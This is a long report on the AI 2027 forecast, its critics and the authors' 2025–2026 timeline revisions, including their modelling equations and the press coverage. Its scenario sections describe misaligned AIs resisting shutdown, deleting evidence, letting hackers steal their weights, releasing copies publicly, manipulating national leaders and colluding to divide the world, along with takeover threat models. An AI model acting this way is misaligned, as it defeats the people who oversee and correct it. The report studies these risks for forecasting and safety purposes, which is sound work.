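In the story, Consensus-1 releases a dozen engineered diseases in major cities. They spread without symptoms until nearly everyone has them, and a chemical spray then makes them deadly. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* that this would be much harder than it sounds. He accepted the story's fast progress for the sake of argument, but objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though AI cures most diseases by 2029 in the same story.

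Buterin listed defences that people are already developing. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Tests that warn people within hours that they are infected might cut it by another factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these might cut transmission by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5), which he thought would stop even measles from spreading. Constantly checking the air for unfamiliar viruses would make it hard for a disease to infect the whole world unnoticed. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings.

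These defences do not have to work perfectly. An AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose from a failed attack, so a good chance of partial failure might deter it. But Buterin set three conditions for his argument. Local authorities have to run their own physical security instead of relying on Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control what people believe so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

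He was optimistic about the last two. Once everyone has AIs that find software bugs, developers can fix the bugs before releasing their code, which leaves attackers very little to exploit. He wanted people to defend against persuasion with an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and can warn them when a more powerful AI is manipulating them.

The next day, Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in the race ending knows how to make such an AI. OpenBrain never learns to make its models loyal to anyone, and DeepCent's are misaligned too. He imagined that in 2028 the leading companies would buy, partner with or crush their competitors, so nearly all new technology would come from AIs working together against people. Those AIs could fund impressive defence projects and neglect the ones that would stop them.

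Kokotajlo conceded that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, including a bioweapon, and he suspected that a real takeover would be messier than the story. But a defender would need an aligned AI close to the frontier, and he feared that even six months behind would be too far. He expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months in the race. Surviving the first attack would not be enough either, because a country such as France would still face robot armies from the world's two largest economies.

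Davidson, the Forethought researcher, was more hopeful. If rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, he wrote, a six-month lag looks less serious. He also doubted that the AI could neglect defensive research without anyone noticing. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the fifty most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that was missing from the AI's list, that would be evidence that the AI was neglecting defence.

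Kokotajlo compared this to the way the public treats OpenAI. Outside experts could easily list reforms that would stop the company from gaining too much power. OpenAI has not adopted them, but people do not agree that this proves bad intentions. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that a united OpenBrain would have far more leverage over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed, but he expected that by then OpenBrain's leaders would trust the AI and only a few junior employees would suspect it.

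They also discussed whether several misaligned AIs would join forces. Finnveden thought the AIs could probably overthrow humanity together and divide the world. Davidson asked why no AI would side with people and expose the others, especially as people can back their promises with laws and courts. Finnveden replied that people would probably not offer enough. Even if offering the AIs a large share of all future resources would keep humanity safe, he put the chance of humanity doing so at under 50%.

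Buterin's defences are therefore more convincing as a proposal for what to build than as an objection to the race ending on its own terms. They need at least one capable AI that is not on the attackers' side, and the story has none. Buterin and Kokotajlo both thought that it was dangerous to stake everything on building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned, and that a later superintelligence would leave more time to prepare.

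### What changes when several companies compete

AI 2027 has one dominant company because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team started writing in early 2024. Lifland later thought they could have foreseen a closer race, since several companies would have similar amounts of computing power.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project explored such a race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which Steven Veld wrote while he was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. OpenBrain's two close rivals are NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. Besides making the race closer, the scenario has Agent-4 resist a shutdown and assumes that alignment is slightly easier, the American government is somewhat more competent and AIs are more manipulative. It keeps the 2027 dates.

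Competition makes the companies release their models earlier, so the public sees an accident that does not happen in AI 2027. NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software to make it faster, and four patients die. The company finds that the AI knew about the risk and told nobody. It then raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%.

In September, Agent-4 realises that OpenBrain may catch it. It does not want to escape on its own, because it would have little computing power and no allies. It helps run OpenBrain's security and uses that position to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The AI at DeepCent, a Chinese company, is also misaligned, and the two agree to work together there.

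The American government then orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the AI from Elaris Labs, to test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 grows surer that Agent-4 is working against people, but Agent-4 has deleted the best evidence and accuses Elara-3 in return. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President still shuts Agent-4 down, on the grounds that it is probably misaligned, and later forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris.

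A decision like this saves humanity in AI 2027's slowdown ending, but here Agent-4 already has copies hidden around the world. On 5 November it releases itself on public websites, where any government with enough computing power can download it. It contacts the leaders of several dozen countries and claims that the United States shut it down because it would not serve American dominance. These leaders have no comparable AI, so they have more reason than Washington or Beijing to accept its help.

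A takeover therefore no longer depends on one company and one government. After 5 November nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of Agent-4, so a shutdown stops being an option a month before the point of no return in AI 2027. But Agent-4 has less computing power than it would have had at OpenBrain, and the United States openly opposes it. It does not expect to take over soon, and it considers bargaining with people for a share of future resources instead. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the scenario ends with humanity keeping the Earth while Agent-4 and its Chinese partner take the stars.

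Competition between companies gives the government a more trustworthy AI to turn to, but it also gives a misaligned AI more places to hide and more people to play off against each other. Lifland was unsure whether competition would help on balance. He thought three companies would make it much less likely that a few people ended up with all the power, but suspected that whichever company won the government's trust could crush the others.

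### The chance of a takeover

None of the authors' percentages above is the probability of a takeover. Lifland also told AXRP how likely he thought extinction was if a misaligned AI were in charge: "I'm less than 50% that it would kill all humans." He added that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. These estimates don't cover how likely such an AI is to take charge.

He reasoned that keeping people alive would require very little of the AI. For example, it could move everyone to Antarctica and build on the rest of the planet with only a small delay. An AI that cared about people even slightly might think this worth doing. It might also spare people as part of an implicit bargain with distant aliens who care about humans. In this kind of bargain, called acausal trade, the two sides have no contact, and each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. If Lifland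 is right, a takeover would more likely than not leave some people alive, and it might be impossible to date to a single day.

Lifland was describing the story, not forecasting, when he said "the point of no return was in late 2027 or end of 2027." Kokotajlo gave even odds of a point of no return by 2030, but he made that forecast more than four years before AI 2027 was published.

A forecast for superintelligence gives only an upper limit on the chance of this kind of takeover by the same date. Suppose each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of holding once a superintelligence exists. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. They are probably not independent, since a government that trusts a misaligned AI is also more likely to give it factories and to leave its rivals weak. If the conditions all hold or fail together, the chance is 80%.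 Someone with these estimates could therefore put the risk anywhere from 33% to 80%, and would still have to estimate how long the AI would wait before taking over.

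## The new model of December 2025 and the move to later dates

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in AI 2027. His usual answer about the date of AGI had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". This was only slightly later than his August forecast. In the AI Futures Project's record, his median was 2028 when he published the story and the end of 2029 by August. Lifland made a larger change, putting his AGI median at 2035 in November, two years later than in July, because of early results from a new computer model.

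The AI Futures Project released the model on 31 December 2025. It replaced the separate April models of timelines and takeoff with one set of equations that covers the period from the present to superintelligence. Some of its inputs are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland and Kokotajlo each chose their own values, so the model gives two sets of dates.

### How the model works

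The model measures AI ability in "effective compute". This is the amount of computing power a company would need to train an AI as good as the best one at a given date, if it still used the training methods of late 2025. It has two parts:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

A company with three times the computing power, and methods that get twice as much out of each chip, has six times the effective compute.

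The first stage ends with an automated coder (AC). To estimate how much effective compute an AC needs, the model matches the time horizons in METR's trend to levels of effective compute, then extends the relationship to a horizon long enough for an AC. The model uses time horizons only for this estimate, as one of the modellers explained in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong.

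The model also uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AIs can do before the AC. The curve reaches 100% at that point, and the modellers fitted its lower part to their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.

Automating most coding tasks gives a limited gain because a project still needs people to do the rest. Suppose AIs do some tasks without using any human time, and people divide their time among the others. With the model's default setting, this multiplies the supply of coding labour by 1 / (share left to people)^1.5. Extra coders are less useful than faster coders, so the model takes roughly the square root of that number to get the equivalent gain in speed.

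| Share of coding tasks that AIs do | Coding labour multiplies by | Same as coders working faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 32 | 5.6 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 32 |

The true gains would be smaller, because running AIs takes computing power. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so AI gives only modest help until coding is almost fully automated. This pattern explains a lot about the model's dates.

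Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments also need chips. In the model, the elasticity of substitution between coding labour and chips is about 0.87, just low enough that chips eventually limit the speed of research. The modellers were very unsure how high that limit is. Their 90% range for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour was 2 to 201 times normal.

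The second stage covers research taste and ends with a superhuman AI researcher. The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand researcher a taste of 3.7, who therefore gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment. As effective compute grows, an AI moves up this scale. At first it can replace only a company's worst researchers, which makes little difference. Once it is better than nearly everyone, the whole company relies on its taste and benefits fully from every improvement. With Kokotajlo's settings, AIs match an AI company's median researcher in May 2030.

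In the third stage, AIs do all the research, and the model shows how far their improvements feed back into faster progress. The same equations apply at every stage:

research effort = research taste × rate of experiments

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. Each time software efficiency doubles, research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^β to keep progress at the same rate. Better software also raises effective compute, which improves the AIs' coding and taste and so increases research effort. Depending on which effect is stronger, the simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until the company gets more chips.

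This stage has to extend the scale of research taste far beyond any human. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have a taste of about 51 (3.7³). One commenter, who had spent about an hour with the modellers, had no idea whether such an AI could really find ideas 50 times better. The reply cited a survey of twelve people that roughly supported the scale up to the level of top researchers, above which no survey can test it.

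### Why full coding automation came three to five years later

The AI Futures Project compared the new model with April's time-horizon model by setting every input to Lifland's median value and running each once. To make the comparison fair, it used the old milestone, the superhuman coder, in both. April's model gave January 2027 on its superexponential curve and September 2028 on its exponential one. The new model gave December 2031, three to five years later.

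The team broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

One of the two causes of the largest item is that the April model did not properly account for diminishing returns in software research, the main fault Lifland had addressed in May.

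It also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research in the years just before a superhuman coder arrives. About half of the overestimate came from the bug that titotal's critique had exposed, and the rest from a more optimistic assumption about how the speed-up grows in those years.

Part of the move to later dates came from corrections that the team had already made. The revisions of May 2025 and the bug fix had moved the old model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The new model's median for a superhuman coder was in 2032, only two or three years after the corrected date.

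New evidence explains little of the five-year shift. Its only clear contribution is 0.6 years, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the April settings predicted. That figure leaves out some evidence for an earlier date, such as the strong result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's 50% time horizon. The slower growth in computing power and staff was mostly a new projection rather than something the team had observed. The date moved mainly because the team had found out why the April model was too optimistic from the start, not because AI progress had stalled in 2025.

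### How much still depends on METR's trend

The new model is far more detailed than its predecessor, but its date for an AC still depends on how METR's trend continues. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised this dependence in February. Changing the input that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. METR doubted that anyone could estimate this input precisely, because it is unclear what a very long time horizon means. It thought direct measures such as uplift would give much narrower ranges. In August 2026 the AI 2027 team added an option based on coding uplift, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes.

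When he released the model, Kokotajlo was also "quite nervous" about relying so much on the trend, though he knew of no better single source of evidence. With his other settings unchanged, an exponential curve delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. But if time horizons kept doubling every four months, as they had recently, even an exponential curve would put the AC in 2030.

Kokotajlo doubted that the recent pace of progress would last. Companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts, and this could explain the faster progress since 2024. Once reinforcement learning took up most of the computing power for training, companies would no longer be able to increase it so quickly. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

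A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog rejected the superexponential curve altogether. The physicist argued that chess programs are far better than any grandmaster, but they don't solve infinitely long puzzles. A programmer might spend ten years of a forty-year career writing software, so an AI with a ten-year time horizon could already do anything one person could. Its horizon could then keep growing at the usual rate without ever becoming infinite.

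One author answered with a simple explanation of why it might. An AI starts a task ahead of a person because it is fast and knows a lot, but the person makes steadier progress and eventually catches up. The time horizon is how long that takes. If the AI starts 10 points ahead and the person gains on it by 1 point an hour, the horizon is 10 hours. If the AI improves until the person gains only a tenth of a point an hour, the horizon is 100 hours, and if the person no longer gains at all, it is infinite. A modest improvement in the AI's ability to make steady progress can therefore lengthen its horizon greatly.

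The physicist replied that neither people nor AIs make progress in a straight line, and that on hard problems extra time brings ever smaller gains until it stops helping. METR's data can't settle this, because METR did not take the measurements the picture requires of how AIs' work improves with more time. The picture shows how the horizon could rise sharply, but it doesn't show when that would happen.

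The other problem is choosing how long a time horizon an AI needs to count as an AC. Lifland had raised his requirement on METR's tasks from ten years in April to 125 years, even though the April figure was for a superhuman coder, which is a stronger AI than an AC. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* called both 3 years and 125 years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and taste become the main limits on research. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years and had set his own requirement lower. This difference helps explain why his forecast and Lifland's were years apart even though they used the same model.

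### The authors' own forecasts

Both authors treated the model as one input to their overall forecasts. The table compares these forecasts with the ones they held in April 2025. The dates are medians, and the April figures for full coding automation refer to the superhuman coder.

| | Kokotajlo, April 2025 | Kokotajlo, winter 2025–26 | Lifland, April 2025 | Lifland, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
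| Full coding automation | 2028 | Late 2029 | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| AGI (TED-AI) | 2028 | December 2030 | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Time from AC to superintelligence | – | 1.5 years | – | 2 years |

Adding the length of Kokotajlo's forecast takeoff to his AC date puts superintelligence (ASI) in about mid-2031. The same sum for Lifland gives mid-2034, but his median for ASI must be later than January 2035, because he gave only even odds that the weaker TED-AI would exist by then. Adding medians can give the wrong date when a later AC tends to go with a slower takeoff.

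With Lifland's settings, the model gave a date of late 2030 for an AC, and he added about a year and a half to it. As in April, he did so partly to allow for mistakes in the model, though he thought simple errors were less likely because the team had tested it more. He also expected a shortage of good training data to slow progress a little, since companies can't always replace it with data that AIs produce. Lifland was still very uncertain, with a 10% chance of an AC by the middle of 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2085.

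Kokotajlo kept the model's median, although his intuition favoured earlier dates. He wrote that, given how much had changed in the previous five years, "we just aren't more than 5 years away from the AC milestone". He thought the two most plausible obstacles were that AIs could not keep learning on the job and that they needed far more examples than people do. But he wasn't sure that companies had to solve either problem before AI could greatly speed up AI research. He widened his forecast in both directions, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

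Other methods did little to make the team more confident. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The team gave these results little weight because they depended so much on the wording of the questions. A combination of prediction markets gave 2030. The leading AI companies had combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo gave this extrapolation some weight, and said that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would make him expect AGI earlier, while a doubling or less would make him expect it later.

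Kokotajlo also had private information that suggested earlier dates. He planned to revisit his forecast in one to three months and expected to move it earlier.

### A slower takeoff, but not a slow one

In the April 2025 forecast, the median takeoff from superhuman coder to superintelligence lasted about a year. With Lifland's settings, the new model gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least that fast.

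The main reason was a less optimistic view of research taste. Consider a company whose AIs already do all the research, and ignore any extra chips or better coding. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Compared with the doubling before it, each new doubling of the progress multiplier then takes:

2^(β/m − 1) times as long

If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and each doubling is quicker than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". If m is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the last.

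In April's model, the equivalent figure was about 0.7, so each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, the second would take about four and the third about three. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, β is 1.27 times m, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. After a first doubling of six months, the second would take about seven months and the third almost nine.

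The team traced most of this change to its estimate of how quickly AIs gain research taste. It based that estimate on how fast AIs had moved through the range of human ability on other measures, such as games and tests, and assumed that taste would improve similarly. This evidence is better than a guess but indirect, since hardly anyone had measured research taste in AIs. In 38% of the simulations the doublings still got faster, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in April.

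The new model also allows the supply of chips to grow, which April's takeoff forecast did not. A company whose software progress slows can therefore still reach superintelligence by buying more computing power. This makes extremely long takeoffs less likely as well as very short ones.

Fast takeoffs tended to go with early dates, because some of the same inputs determine how much AI helps both before and after full coding automation. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% sped up faster than in April, about twice the share among all simulations. If AI 2027 is right about when coding becomes automated, its fast takeoff is therefore more plausible. Kokotajlo was not sure about this link. He suggested that if full automation came later, companies would have so many chips by then that takeoff might be extremely fast.

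Lifland thought the model made takeoff too slow. It leaves out AIs that design and build better chips or speed up the wider economy, and it does not account for researchers switching to work that needs fewer experiments. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an AC from 43% to 60%, and within one year from 26% to 30%. His median takeoff was therefore two years, compared with more than three in the model.

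### How the press reported a delayed apocalypse

In January 2026 several news outlets reported the new model as a delay to the end of humanity. On 7 January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) carried the line "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The *Washington Post* used the line "The world has a few more years".

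None of the model's milestones is a takeover, so the model could not have pushed back a takeover date. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* mentioned this and also called the forecast a "doom timeline". It reported a delay of about three years and gave 2034 as the new prediction for superintelligence.

These two figures are inconsistent, because superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in AI 2027, and a move to 2034 would be a delay of at least six years. The three-year figure matched the announcement's original comparison between the old and new models' dates for full coding automation. The team later changed that comparison to three to five years. The Independent also presented Kokotajlo's "around 2030" as his explanation of the new model, although he wrote it in November, before the model came out.

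The 2034 date almost certainly came from the model's website. By default, the site showed one run with all of Lifland's inputs set to their medians. Readers understood the headline date for an AC to be 2031, and one commenter found a setting where superintelligence followed 2.7 years after the AC, which fits 2034. The site labelled the default settings as Lifland's, but journalists credited the result to Kokotajlo. TechCentral.ie later repeated 2034 as the view of "Kokotajlo and his colleagues".

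The 2034 date for superintelligence was not Lifland's overall forecast either. He gave even odds of TED-AI, a less capable AI, by January 2035, a year and a half earlier than the model's median with his settings. The 2034 date was earlier than both medians because it came from a single run.

On 27 January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published a correction. They objected to three mistakes:

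- The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027.
- Four outlets had compared the most likely year from April with the new model's median-input run, and the *Washington Post* had also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four outlets had treated Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved about two and a half years later since April, and Lifland's three and a half, if a year given without a month is counted as the middle of that year. These are large changes for nine months, but much smaller than the jump from 2027 to 2034 that readers could infer from the news.

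The AI Futures Project accepted that the comparison was "tricky" to get right, because it had not published its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Some of its followers had made the same mistake, including a blog reader who saw a move from 2027 to 2031 and wrote that he trusted the team less after so drastic a change. Kokotajlo told another reader that his shift was "more like from 2027 to 2029". Even that seems to start from the story's year, since his median in April had been 2028. He still thought the story had the right sequence of events, but that they would probably take about two years longer.

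The team changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. One of the authors told a reader of the AI Futures Project's correction that the team had also written to each of the publications. Only one replied, and it denied that its article had any errors.

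## Scoring the scenario and moving the dates earlier, February to September 2026

By August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had each moved their median forecast for an automated coder (AC) about two years earlier than their winter estimates, so January's newspaper reports of a delay were out of date. They had also begun to grade AI 2027 against real events, which gave them another way to estimate the dates.

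### How the story compared with 2025

In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the story with events up to the end of 2025. The method is to write a detailed story about the future, wait, and check whether events roughly follow it. If they do, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving compared with the story and adjusts the later dates to match. A pace of 100% means events are keeping up with the story, and 50% means they are moving half as fast.

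| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Growth on the way to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 104% of that pace |
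| Largest training run | Growing | Probably no larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Rising from its early-2025 level | About where the team had thought it was in early 2025 |

The 104% pace for time horizons is relative to a typical path in the April 2025 model. The pace was only 66% when compared with the curve that the team had mistakenly put on the story's website.

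The team grouped the predictions into categories and combined the categories into an overall figure of 58–66%, which it summarised as roughly 65%. Taken individually, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team trusted those figures less because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and its main uncertainty was how capable an AI a given amount of computing power would produce. That reason is sensible, but the choice of average alone can change the overall figure by 26 percentage points.

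Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 proved accurate. Coding agents took on longer jobs with less supervision, but were still unreliable. The team's clearest mistake was placing OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. It now put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. A reader added that companies seemed to release their best models within about a month of having them, whereas OpenBrain keeps its models internal for much longer. One author agreed in the comments and said he had forgotten to mention it.

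By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the pace was nearer 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. Some of this increase came from new data, as revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had caught up with it. But the team had also dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, including a badly wrong one for SWE-bench, so the February and August figures are not fully comparable.

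### What the story got wrong about 2026

In August, the team graded the story's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", as very accurate and its mid-2026 section as less accurate. In the mid-2026 section, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and makes a major effort to acquire chips. The team thought it would probably have heard if this had happened.

AI 2027 was much more accurate about China's capabilities than about its government. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the team estimated the real gap at seven months. The team also still considered 12% a reasonable guess for China's share of the world's computing power. The error about the government matters to the plot because fear of a centralised Chinese project helps persuade the Oversight Committee to keep using Agent-4.

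The team also marked down its own forecast on security. By this point in the story, OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hackers and disloyal staff. The team doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the same level, because neither company was yet secure against AI agents.

AI 2027 was most wrong about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all on the survey measure the team had chosen. The team wondered whether the measure was a poor one, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. This error has little bearing on the dates, since AI does not improve faster when more people notice it.

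### The 17% objection

The blog Second Thoughts objected to the overall grade of 65%. It argued that the most important part of the forecast is "AI software R&D uplift", the team's newer name for the progress multiplier, because the scenario's events in 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development. The blogger wrote that, by the team's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. The 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and datacentre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world.

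Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% described the pace of progress, not the level of uplift, and that most of the shortfall came from revising their estimate of the starting point. After AI 2027 was written, METR published a trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. After seeing that result, the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025.

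A made-up example shows how this produces such a low grade. Suppose the scenario has AI speeding up research by 30% at the start of a year and 60% at the end, and the authors later decide that the real figures were 5% and 35%. The speed-up grew by 30 points, as predicted. But measured from the old starting point of 30%, it grew by only 5 points, so the pace is 5/30, or 17%, of the predicted one.

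The blogger accepted the explanation and added two corrections to the post. The reply shows that uplift was not growing at a sixth of the expected speed, but the objection was still partly right. AI was helping less than the authors had believed, so it had further to go before it could drive a takeoff. Nobody can observe uplift directly, and Lifland called the team's figure "more of an educated guess".

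Kokotajlo also thought AI revenue was closely related to real-world ability, and it was ahead of the scenario. The blogger answered that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic combined was extraordinary for such a young technology, but still low for AIs as capable as the benchmarks implied. That would fit with businesses having trouble putting AI to use.

Another reader argued that AI 2027 combines two stories, fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a huge break from it, and that a good grade for the first doesn't show that the second will happen. Lifland expected some evidence to appear before the break, but thought people would have to interpret it carefully. In February, he and Kokotajlo had guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

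### Turning a pace into a date

To turn a pace into a date, the team divides the story's waiting time by the pace. It counts from April 2025 to the start of 2027, which is 21 months:

new date = April 2025 + (21 months / pace)

| Pace | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the story | 21 months | January 2027 |
| 90% | 23 months | March 2027 |
| 75% | 28 months | August 2027 |
| 70% | 30 months | October 2027 |
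| 65% | 32 months | December 2027 |
| 60% | 35 months | March 2028 |

January 2027 is two months before the story's superhuman coder arrives, and that AI is slightly stronger than an AC. The choice of starting milestone can change the year the calculation gives. In April 2026 the team wrote that a 65% pace would bring an AC in 2028, which matches the calculation if it starts from the superhuman coder in March 2027.

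At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same division moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. But the team expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, so it included that slowdown in its December 2025 model. In that model, the takeoff starts in mid-2028 and ends in mid-2030, whereas division alone gives late 2027 and mid-2029. The model leaves out AIs that speed up chip design, which would make the dates earlier.

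Stretching the years after 2027 makes even less sense. The killing in mid-2030 comes about 63 months into the story, so a pace of 75% would move it to the spring of 2032. But that pace is based on measures such as test scores, revenue and chips in 2025 and 2026. From 2028 the story's timing depends on how fast robot factories multiply and how long the AI chooses to wait, and the graded predictions cover neither. If superintelligence arrived a year late, more chips and better robots might already be in place, so the takeover might take less time, but a government might also have used the extra year to prepare.

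### The April update

On 2 April 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The winter forecasts had put Lifland's median in mid-2032 rather than early 2032.) Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) also moved about a year and a half earlier.

The team gave four main reasons:

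- It switched to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend than the previous version.
- It added results for new models, namely Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
- Both forecasters shortened their estimates of how long time horizons were taking to double. The earlier figure was 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo now chose 4 and Lifland 4.5.
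- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

On a plain exponential curve, ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 months at Kokotajlo's new one. He also lowered the required horizon from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings and saves a little over six more months.

All four changes concern METR's trend, and the new measurements and new models were two of the reasons for the shorter doubling time, so the changes are not four separate pieces of evidence. METR itself had criticised the team in February for relying on that trend.

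The team also had evidence from the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some company researchers the team respected still expected AI to automate AI research sooner than the team did. The team gave their views a little weight. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies had thought an AC was possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect one must count slightly in favour.

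FutureSearch, which had made the most cautious of the April 2025 forecasts, also moved earlier. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters brought the date for a superhuman coder forward from 2032 to 2031. (The 2032 matches FutureSearch's model result from the year before. Its overall median was then 2033.)

The forecaster was struck by how much of the story seemed to be coming true. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become very good at hacking as a by-product of getting better at coding, like the story's Agent-1, and Anthropic had let only about 40 organisations use it. The American government had also turned against Anthropic over safety. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, but a federal judge blocked the order.

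FutureSearch admitted that it had no way to measure how accurate a story is, and some of its parallels are loose. For example, it matched the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to a line in AI 2027 about safety sympathisers losing their jobs or influence, which is a different event. It also saw little sign of the large role that AI 2027 gives China. FutureSearch still thought a superhuman coder in March 2027 was unlikely, because the obstacles it had named a year earlier all seemed real, though it had become less sure how much they would slow progress.

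### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August the team had two more ways to estimate when an AC would arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote with Halstead, conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including uncertainty about the time horizon an AC would need and disagreement about the shape of the curve.

The team's new favourite method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. If that quantity doubles at a steady rate, then:

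months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimate for uplift in August 2026 was 2. He took 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, an Anthropic staff survey from April had an average of 4. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

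Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months. The figure in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1, which AI adds, had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But the second survey was about Mythos Preview, which was unusually good for its date, and correcting for that gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense that progress was slower.

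The surveys are weak evidence for a trend because the first figure was a median for people chosen as the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo thought Anthropic's employees probably overestimated their uplift, but pointed out that a constant bias would have little effect on the doubling time.

Finally, he assumed that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part that AI adds would then have to grow from 1 to 19:

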